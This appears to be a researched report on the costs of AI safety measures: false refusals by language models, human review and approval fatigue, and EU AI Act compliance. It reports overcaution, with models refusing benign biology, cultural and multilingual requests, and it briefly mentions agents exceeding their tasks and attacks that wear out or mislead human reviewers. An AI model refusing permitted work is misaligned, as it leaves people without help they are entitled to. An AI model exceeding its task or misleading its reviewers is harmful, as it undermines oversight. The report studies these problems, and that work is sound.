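Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Refusals of harmless prompts in the hard set fell from 57% to 13% over successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. The trade-off varies between models. When the researchers used a system prompt to ask for safe and helpful answers, GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large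 refused about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones.

Some of the refusals on the hard set may be correct. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the safety check would be harmful too. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard set. They believe the real number is lower, but the hard set is made up of prompts that several models refused, and choosing prompts this way would tend to pick out the harmful ones.

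Newer models do much better on the older false-refusal tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on public test sets in August 2026 and found few refusals left to measure on the classic tests. The hard set remains difficult for some systems. Claude Opus 5's input classifier blocked 17.4% of its prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounts for about three quarters of these refusals, so retraining the model would leave them in place.

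Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had among the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model. This is compatible with Jordan's result, because prompts in the hard set are much closer to the borderline than most requests. Anthropic still found the trade-off on cybersecurity-related coding tests, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

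### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate doesn't show how refusals are distributed among users. Suppose the hypothetical service has 100,000 users who each send ten requests a day, and it wrongly refuses 500 requests a day, or 0.05%. If those refusals are spread evenly, each user meets one about every 200 days, and rewording the request may solve the problem. If they all fall on the same 100 biologists, each biologist has half of their requests refused every day.

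Biologists face much higher refusal rates with some models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign ones 91.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts run five times, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a biologist whose work resembles those prompts could hardly use Opus 4.7 for it.

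The loss is smaller if the biologist has another source. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% of the full set of prompts, which also included less clearly benign ones. But an attacker could switch models just as easily, so the refusal also gives less protection.

### Culturally sensitive questions

False refusals can also depend on the culture a user asks about. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They compared 29 sensitive questions, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, with 47 ordinary ones, on subjects such as the importance of family.

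Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the ordinary ones. Zahraei and colleagues call this difference of 11.5 percentage points the safety tax. Huang and colleagues used the same term for lost reasoning ability.

For the questions that models did answer, the researchers measured how close they came to the survey results:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / range of the answer scale

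If people in a country average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, its accuracy is 1 − 1.4/3, or 0.53.

Accuracy on answered questions did not fall as training increased refusals. OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67 at those stages. Refusing questions a model would get wrong doesn't fully explain why accuracy held up, because the smaller OLMo-3 7B also became more accurate between pretraining and DPO on questions it had answered at every stage.

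Zahraei and colleagues argue that models often withhold an answer they already have, which the researchers call an "alignment veto". When models refused a sensitive question, their internal probabilities for the possible answers implied an accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. The gap is small, and it disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

Model size had no clear relation to the extra refusals. Across 17 models of known size, the correlation was 0.17, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 had almost no extra refusals and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions, so such refusals seem avoidable.

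The refusal counts are somewhat too high. An AI judge labelled the responses, and when three people reread 500 that it had labelled as refusals, they found that 27% contained a real answer, often after a disclaimer. Correcting for this lowered the average tax across all 26 models from 7.3 points to 6.2.

Users can sometimes avoid these refusals by rewording the question. Models refused 24.1% of sensitive questions when asked in English to answer as a citizen of the country, but 17.6% when asked how an average citizen would answer.

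### Costs in different languages

The language of a request can matter too. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) took 100 harmless prompts from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard set, and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Four open models answered the prompts, and so did a copy of each model with its refusals removed. GPT-5-mini then judged whether the model's answer or its copy's was more helpful.

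The disadvantage of refusals is measured as the share of comparisons won by the copy without them. A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means the two versions did equally well.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
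| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 refused harmless requests more often in other languages than in English, but Llama-3.3 did not on average, and Qwen3 refused them less often. Yoon and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that people who use other languages consistently face more of these refusals than English speakers. They suggest that Qwen3's safety training doesn't fully take effect outside English. This fits the results for Korean, where Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 10.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 6.7% in English. It doesn't fit the results for Thai, where the rate was the same as in English, or Chinese, where it was 3.5%.

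Counting refusals would miss much of the difference between languages. On XSTest and the main OR-Bench set, the gap in extra refusals was much smaller than the gap in cost. When both versions answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were.

The copies without refusals are an imperfect baseline. In English, the original Gemma-3 won more than 80% of the comparisons. Either safety training had made its answers more helpful, or removing the refusals had damaged the copy. Removing them did at least some damage, since the copy scored 2.5 points lower on general tests in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in the other five languages. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing languages than for measuring the total loss of helpfulness from safety training.

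The comparison between languages partly reflects other differences. On ordinary prompts that shouldn't trigger refusals, Gemma-3 still had a gap of 6.2 points between English and the other languages, about a third of its original gap. Qwen2.5's gap vanished on those prompts, which is better evidence that safety training caused its original gap. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the original gaps shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

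Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, adding safety examples to only one. The examples again led to the most refusals of harmless requests in English, so the two methods agree for this family of models. Nobody has repeated the check on Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, the models for which the effect was larger in other languages.

### Deliberate refusals and cheaper alternatives

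Developers intend some refusals of harmless requests. They often can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one, and may have their systems refuse both because answering one impostor could be catastrophic. The constraint still leaves the researcher without an answer, and better training on the meaning of words wouldn't fix that.

A partial answer can reduce the loss. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" because a model can leave out the dangerous part and still help with the rest. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. An explanation is enough for a student trying to understand a topic, but not for an engineer who needs working code.

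Developers can also try to reduce false refusals by changing how they write the refusals in their training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested such changes and found negligible differences on six tests of general ability.

Verified access lets a developer set a higher refusal threshold for professionals, who are less likely than anonymous users to send harmful requests. If the hypothetical service spent $50 checking each of its 100 biologists, restoring their 500 requests a day over 250 working days would cost $5,000, or $0.04 per request. The service would still have to watch for stolen or shared accounts.

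A service can also pass blocked requests to a less capable model. At the service's usual price of $0.01 per answer, handling 500 requests a day this way would cost at most $5. If the weaker model answered 400 of them well enough, only 100 users would go without help. This is safe only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help.

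## Human review of AI decisions

A service can also pass a doubtful case to a person instead of to a weaker model. A person costs far more per case than a classifier, and how much protection the review provides depends on what the reviewer knows, how much time they have and how many cases they have already seen that day.

### Where people enter the process

| Form of review | Example | What mainly drives the cost |
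|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A caseworker signs before a benefit stops | Every decision waits for a person |
| Review of selected cases | A lender's staff check applications close to the threshold | The escalation rate |
| Appeal afterwards | A refused applicant asks for a second look | How many people complain |
| General supervision | A manager watches error rates and can switch the system off | Salaries, at almost any level of traffic |

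Having a person approve each decision can stop a mistake before it does harm, but it also delays every correct decision. Appeals keep the organisation's costs down because it pays to review only the cases that people contest. If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 100 of them appeal, the organisation pays for 100 reviews and the other 900 people remain wrongly refused. A supervisor can spot a pattern that no single case reveals, though usually too late to help the people already affected.

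Companies often combine these forms, and EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two modes in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents. In one, a person can only confirm or block a proposed action. In the other, which takes longer, the person can also correct the action or add information before it goes ahead.

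### The cost of a review

Let *N* be the number of decisions a day, *e* the escalation rate, *t* the minutes per case and *w* the hourly wage. Then:

daily cost = *N* × *e* × (*t* / 60) × *w* + waiting time + training + spare capacity

Suppose the hypothetical service sends one in a thousand of its million daily requests to a reviewer, who spends five minutes on each and earns $40 an hour. The reviews take about 83 hours and cost $3,333 a day in wages. A monitor that adds 20% to computing costs checks all million requests for $2,000 a day. Each review costs $3.33, as much as the computing for 333 requests. The $1 per review assumed in the first section would buy only 90 seconds of this reviewer's time.

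The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Daily wages |
|---|---|
| Original example | $3,333 |
| One request in 10,000 goes to review | $333 |
| One request in 100 goes to review | $33,333 |
| One minute per case | $667 |
| 20 minutes per case | $13,333 |
| $15 an hour | $1,250 |
| $100 an hour | $8,333 |

Reviewers' wages would equal the monitor's $2,000 a day if each case took three minutes, if reviewers earned $24 an hour, or if they handled 600 cases a day, with the other factors unchanged. Because the formula multiplies these factors, errors in them compound. A service that reviewed one in 100 of a million daily requests, at 20 minutes per review and $100 an hour, would pay $333,333 a day in wages.

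The escalation rate has the widest plausible range. Anthropic's activation probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. If people reviewed that share of the hypothetical service's traffic instead, their wages would be about $183,000 a day, or 18 times the service's total computing bill.

Wages for time spent on cases are only part of the cost. The 83 hours fill 10.4 eight-hour shifts, so 11 reviewers could just manage them, but they would be busy 95% of the time and requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait before a review starts is:

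average wait = *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With five-minute cases, the wait is 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes at 95%. Waits are shorter for a team sharing one queue, but they still rise steeply as spare time runs out. If the service hires 13 reviewers, each is busy about 80% of the time, and the service pays $4,160 a day, including $827 for spare time.

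If each of the 1,000 users then waits ten minutes and values each minute at $0.10, waiting adds $1,000. Giving each reviewer a week of paid training a year adds $57 a day. The total is about $5,200, over 50% more than the wages alone.

### When a case should go to a person

Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong about a case, *L* the cost of a mistake and *r* the cost of a review. If the AI decides alone, the expected cost is *q* × *L*. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes takes the case, the cost is *r*. The organisation should therefore send the case to the reviewer when:

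*q* × *L* > *r*, or equivalently *q* > *r* / *L*

Under Chow's rule, an AI should pass a case to a person when the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, is more than the cost of a review. At $3.33 per review, a person should see a case with a $100 mistake at stake if the AI has more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong. For a $10 mistake, the threshold is 33%. If a mistake costs less than $3.33, review is never worth the money. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. Declining to decide is called the reject option.

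The two possible mistakes often have different costs. Suppose that missing a disease costs $1,000, a false alarm $500 and a review $10. If the AI estimates the chance of disease at *p*, calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of $1,000 × *p*, and calling the patient ill has an expected cost of $500 × (1 − *p*). A person should review the case when both expected costs are above $10, which happens when *p* is between 1% and 98%.

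Real reviewers also make mistakes. If *h* is the reviewer's chance of being wrong about the same case, the rule becomes:

(*q* − *h*) × *L* > *r*

A review can be worth more on a case the AI is surer about, if the reviewer is much more accurate than the AI on that case. Suppose a mistake costs $100 and a review costs $3.33. On a blurred document, the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer 18%, so a review saves only $2 on average. On a message in local slang, the AI is wrong 8% of the time and the reviewer 2%, so a review saves $6 on average. The AI should decide on the document itself and send the message to the reviewer.

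Learning-to-defer methods estimate *q* and *h* from past cases for which the organisation knows the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. Some train the AI at the same time, to focus the training on the cases it will keep. Collecting the data costs money, because people have to review a sample of the cases that the finished system would leave to the AI. The estimates can become inaccurate if reviewers behave differently once they see only the hard cases.

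### Radiologists with an AI assistant

The value of review depends heavily on how people use the AI's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's estimated chance of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. One group read every patient's X-ray in all four of these setups, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

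Definitive tests don't exist for many of these conditions, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. The AI matched their average more closely than 78% of the radiologists did, although the AI had seen only the X-rays.

Showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Their own estimates moved towards the AI's, and they became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but less accurate when it was unsure. They also took about 4% longer, or seven seconds on an average reading of 2.79 minutes. Showing them the patient's clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance from the specialists' answer by 4%.

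Agarwal and colleagues found two errors in how the radiologists combined the evidence. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. When its estimate alone should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten, they multiplied the odds by about 1.8. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted the shared evidence twice. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have done better than either the AI or most colleagues.

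The researchers then worked out who should read each X-ray for signs of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. For each option, they added the expected cost of mistakes to the cost of the radiologist's time, which they put at $10 a case. The AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. At $100, a $10 reading is worth paying for only if it prevents the equivalent of one missed diagnosis in every ten cases. If a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, the reading needs to prevent the equivalent of only one in every 1,000 cases.

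When missed diagnoses are very costly, the best arrangement has radiologists read about 51% of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate. The split with the fewest costly mistakes also saves $4.90 a case compared with having radiologists read every case unaided.

The AI was an academic model from 2019, and a newer system that also read the clinical history might leave less for radiologists to add. Training might teach radiologists to use the AI's estimates better. But in this study, the usual design, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, still required a full reading by a radiologist, and the AI did not make that reading more accurate.

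### Oversight that exists on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues more broadly against relying on reviewers. Many policies let public agencies use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility.

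Green also argues that requiring oversight can do harm, because it gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage. Suppose an agency's staff get 5% of decisions wrong and a new algorithm gets 10% wrong. The agency expects reviewers to catch 80% of the algorithm's mistakes, which would leave an error rate of 2%, so it adopts the algorithm. If the reviewers catch only 10%, the error rate is 9%. The agency would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of review, so it now makes nearly twice as many mistakes as it would have without that promise.

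The strongest argument for keeping human reviewers is that they often know things the software does not. Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, and the best division of work still gave them about half the cases. Reviewers may also fail because of how the agency organises their work, for instance if it shows them the algorithm's answer first and gives them no other evidence. An agency can change that and measure the result. If it hid 100 known errors among the normal cases and reviewers caught 60, it would know their detection rate to within about ten percentage points. At $3.33 per review, the test would cost $333.

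This reply is stronger against Green's first argument than his second. Radiologists are highly trained and spend almost three minutes on each patient, so their results are weak evidence about how well a caseworker with 30 seconds would do. An agency that has never tested its reviewers has no good reason to rely on them, so their review still gives a false sense of security.

### Approval fatigue

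Approval before action is most frequent with coding agents, many of which ask permission before running commands or changing files on a user's computer. Users soon stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that users trust an agent or have checked its work.

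*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Such users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. It might show a routine-looking command to run a setup script, while the dangerous code was inside the script.

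More escalation can therefore make a system less safe. The number of harmful actions stopped by review equals the number sent to the reviewer times the share the reviewer notices. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A selective filter sends the user 50 actions for review, including eight of the harmful ones, and the user notices 90% of those, or about seven. A cautious filter sends 500 actions, including all ten harmful ones, but the tired user notices only 40% of those, or four. The cautious filter takes ten times as much of the user's time and stops fewer harmful actions.

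*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which the safest escalation rate is below 100%. The model uses real risk scores but simulated reviewers, so developers can't use it to determine the best rate. Attackers might also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind research on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

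Developers can reduce the number of prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, and having it ask permission only when it needs to leave. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If a session had 200 prompts and each took ten seconds, this would save 28 minutes, or almost $19 at $40 an hour. But the sandbox has to be set up correctly, and an agent inside it can still do more than it was asked to, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw.

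Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. This takes fewer decisions and gives the user more context, but the user has to judge the steps before seeing their results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users also have their own work to do while they check permissions, accuracy, safety and possible consequences. A dedicated reviewer would not have this competing work, but would add to the wage bill.

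### Twice the code and half the comments

Review can also weaken when people produce more work than their colleagues can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can examine before it takes effect.

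The average developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused the whole increase. With strict controls for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to AI. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load doubled.

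| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The share with a written comment fell, but the number rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did more careful work in total. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

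The loss of review had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review prevented few serious defects. But these measures can miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and review also teaches developers about each other's work. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

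Restoring the earlier level of review might have cost less than the AI tools whose output overwhelmed reviewers. For a developer who writes 44.3 pull requests a month, raising the share reviewed from 68% back to 89% would mean reviewing about nine more. Assuming, for illustration, that each review takes 15 minutes and reviewers cost $80 an hour, that is $186 a month. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code alone. Reviewers' time was probably a tighter limit than money, since AI-written changes already took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to completion.

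The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its experience may be extreme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller gap in a wider study of AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

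### Verification as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this bottleneck to spread through the economy. Their theoretical model compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of doing the task, while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall.

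Suppose a person can do a task for $45. An AI can do it for $5, but checking the result takes an hour of a reviewer's time at $40, so the total is the same. If the AI's price falls to $1, the total is still $41, and even if the AI were free, it would be $40.

A company can save much more by skipping the check. If unchecked mistakes cost the company an average of $10 per task, its total cost per task is $11 instead of $41. If the same mistakes cost other people $50, the cost to society is $61, but the company has no financial reason to count the extra $50. Catalini and colleagues call this harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality and expect it to grow as AI takes on work that people can't afford to check.

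They also think skilled reviewers will become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing the routine parts of it, and companies are handing those parts to AI. A shortage would appear in the review formula as a higher wage or longer waits.

Tests and AI monitors can examine work for far less than $40 an hour, but Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same ones. The model can't determine how much the blind spots overlap, so that has to be measured in experiments. The software company's experience fits the prediction that review becomes the bottleneck, but its stable reversal rate shows no sign yet of the hidden damage.

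### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checks to save money. It used a simple calculation rather than modern AI, but it is one of the few cases with public figures for both the expected saving and the eventual cost. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from this scheme. It planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

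The scheme compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. It used income averaging, which spreads annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight. They would therefore appear to have left A$1,000 of income unreported in every fortnight on benefits, and to owe money.

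The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* explains that the robodebt scheme issued a debt notice without human oversight when the comparison suggested an overpayment. No official had to check first what the person had earned in each fortnight. The unlawful notices totalled more than A$1.7 billion. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people.

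The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019. In a 2020 settlement, it agreed to return more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in other unlawful demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. It later agreed to pay another A$475 million, or up to A$548 million with legal and administrative costs. *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (SBS News, 2026) reported that settlement's approval in June 2026 and put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

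Most of the A$2.4 billion seems to be money that the government was never entitled to and either returned or stopped demanding. Compensation and legal costs come to between A$587 million and A$660 million. The New Daily (2023) puts the scheme's net cost at over A$500 million without the class action. This fits costs of about A$941 million and savings of A$406 million, though the article prints both figures a thousand times too large. Adding the compensation and legal costs brings the loss to at least A$1.1 billion, whereas the government had expected to gain A$1.7 billion.

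These sums leave out much of the harm. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused at least three known suicides. The Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes the Commission's description of the scheme as "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms".

Checking every case would have been cheap by comparison. If an official had spent two hours on each of the 866,857 cases at A$60 an hour (the hours and the rate are invented), the work would have cost A$104 million, about 6% of the expected saving. The checks would also have reduced that saving, because many of the debts did not exist.

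Reviewers would have helped only if they had been free to reject the averages and ask for other evidence. An official who merely confirmed the arithmetic would have approved the same false debts. General supervision also failed. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes how people set aside concerns about the scheme's legality, so Green's warning applies to senior officials as well as caseworkers.

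The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended more human contact in specific places. Services Australia, the welfare agency, marks the files of people it considers vulnerable, and the Commission said staff should speak to the person before removing the mark, which should never expire automatically. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, said the government had created thousands of permanent public service jobs to put "the 'human' back into human services". At an assumed A$100,000 a year per job, every thousand jobs cost A$100 million a year, about as much as the one-off check of all 866,857 cases.

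## Complying with AI laws and audits

AI laws often require companies to keep people in charge of their systems, check data and test for errors. Companies must pay for each safeguard and for proof that it exists, which can include technical documents, an outside audit and reports to a regulator.

### The tasks behind a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to loans. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists the duties in the first draft of the law. They included representative training data, human oversight, accuracy and security, along with a quality management system, technical documents and monitoring after sale. The costs of such duties arise at different times:

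| Task | When the company pays |
|---|---|
| Classifying the system | Once per system, and again after a major change |
| Checking data and testing | For each system, and again after retraining |
| Documentation | For each system, with regular updates |
| Human oversight | For as long as the system runs |
| Quality and risk management | Once for the whole company, then upkeep every year |
| Outside audit | At the start, then at intervals |
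| Incident reporting | A standing process, plus staff time for each incident |

### A 2021 estimate for one system

The best-known cost estimates come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered before it proposed the law. The study, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, used the standard cost model, a method from the Netherlands that splits each legal duty into activities such as holding a meeting or correcting errors. Researchers estimate how many minutes each activity takes a normally efficient firm, multiply the time by an hourly wage, and add the cost of extra staff and purchases.

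The team took its standard times from the German government and used a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for information and communication firms. The reference system cost €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Labour | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | €0 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 | €0 | €3,627 |
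| Human oversight | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of the cost of developing the reference system.

Most of the money for human oversight pays for a tenth of a data scientist's time, or about 45 minutes a working day. At five minutes per case, that person could review nine cases a day. This is enough time to monitor error rates and switch the system off, but not to approve individual decisions in large numbers. The hypothetical service in the previous section, which has 1,000 reviews a day, would spend more on reviewers in three days than this estimate allows for a year. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that forms of oversight differ too much for standard times to work well.

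The estimate also depends on the assumed hourly wage. Companies told the researchers that €32 was too low, and the researchers replied that these companies came from richer parts of the EU. At €64 an hour, the total would be about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

The 17% also covers only one year. The extra staff cost €12,800 a year, but the researchers' forecast for the whole economy counts only systems developed in that year. If a company kept the same staff on a system for five years, it would spend about €80,000 on compliance, or 47% of the development cost.

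### Audits and quality management

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of an outside assessment separately. The company would spend 150 hours and €4,800 on paperwork. An independent assessor would spend 49 hours on review, testing and audit at €300 to €400 an hour, which adds €18,200. Only six of the assessor's hours concern human oversight. One manager with experience of such assessments said a complex system could easily take two or three times as long.

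The assessment would cost €23,000, bringing the compliance cost of the reference system to about €52,000, or 31% of its development cost. Its price falls to €16,800 if the AI is part of a product that already needs a safety assessment, because the two checks can share paperwork and testing.

A quality management system costs much more. It is the set of written procedures and internal checks a company uses to control the quality of all its products. For a company with 100 employees and no such system, Renda and colleagues estimated a one-off cost of €193,000 to €330,050, which includes getting one product approved. Upkeep would add €71,400 a year. A company that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at the start.

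These figures rest largely on the experience of one expert in health software at Philips, who based them on the rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the researchers' workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic, which is weak support for applying them to other industries. The study is also inconsistent about the yearly cost of upkeep. Its text counts most of this cost as normal business for companies that already have a quality management system, but its table includes the full €71,400 for them. Without the normal business costs, these companies would pay only €9,000 a year for an audit.

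### Why small companies pay more

Some compliance costs are nearly the same for a company of any size. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of the set-up cost was fixed and that the other half grew with the number of employees. They treated the yearly upkeep as entirely fixed. Their assumptions give these first-year costs for a company with one product and no existing quality management system:

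| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–€252,000 | €17,700–€25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–€319,000 | €4,300–€6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–€401,000 | €2,600–€4,000 |

The smallest company's bill is about two thirds of the largest one's, but it has a tenth of the staff to earn the money.

The number of products matters for the same reason. If *F* is the company's fixed cost, *v* the extra cost of each product and *n* the number of products, then:

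cost per product = *F* / *n* + *v*

At the low end of the estimates for a company with 100 employees, the fixed cost *F* is €251,400 in the first year and the cost per product *v* is €13,000. A company with one high-risk product would pay €264,400 to comply, which is more than the reference system cost to develop. A company with ten would pay about €38,000 per product.

Small companies could reduce *F* by sharing testing facilities or legal advice, as some of their representatives suggested to Renda and colleagues. Others said they might avoid regulated products altogether. That would lower the total spent on compliance, but customers would lose any benefits of those products.

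### How 17% became €31 billion

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had criticised the draft law, published a much larger estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) claimed that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

The €31 billion figure can be reproduced from the CEPS study. Its higher forecast of AI spending in the EU totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. This calculation treats every AI system as high-risk and assumes that no company already does any of the required work. It also includes 2021, although the study assumed the law would take effect in 2022.

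In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected to the first two assumptions. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study estimated at 10% of all AI systems and the Commission at 5% to 15%. The full 17% applies only to companies that do not already meet any of the requirements.

The next table uses the study's higher spending forecast throughout.

| Assumptions | Cost in the EU, 2021–2025 |
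|---|---|
| All systems, no existing safeguards | €31.3 billion |
| All systems, allowing for existing safeguards | €24.2 billion |
| 35% of systems, allowing for existing safeguards | €8.5 billion |
| 10% of systems, allowing for existing safeguards | €2.4 billion |
| As above, plus outside assessments | €4.4 billion |

The share of systems that count as high-risk makes by far the largest difference. The 35% comes from Mueller's estimate of the share of the economy in high-risk sectors. CEPS replied that the law covers particular uses within a sector, such as software that grades students, and not everything a school does with AI. That is a fair reading of the draft, but the 10% was also an assumption, and the researchers wrote that the actual proportion was unknown.

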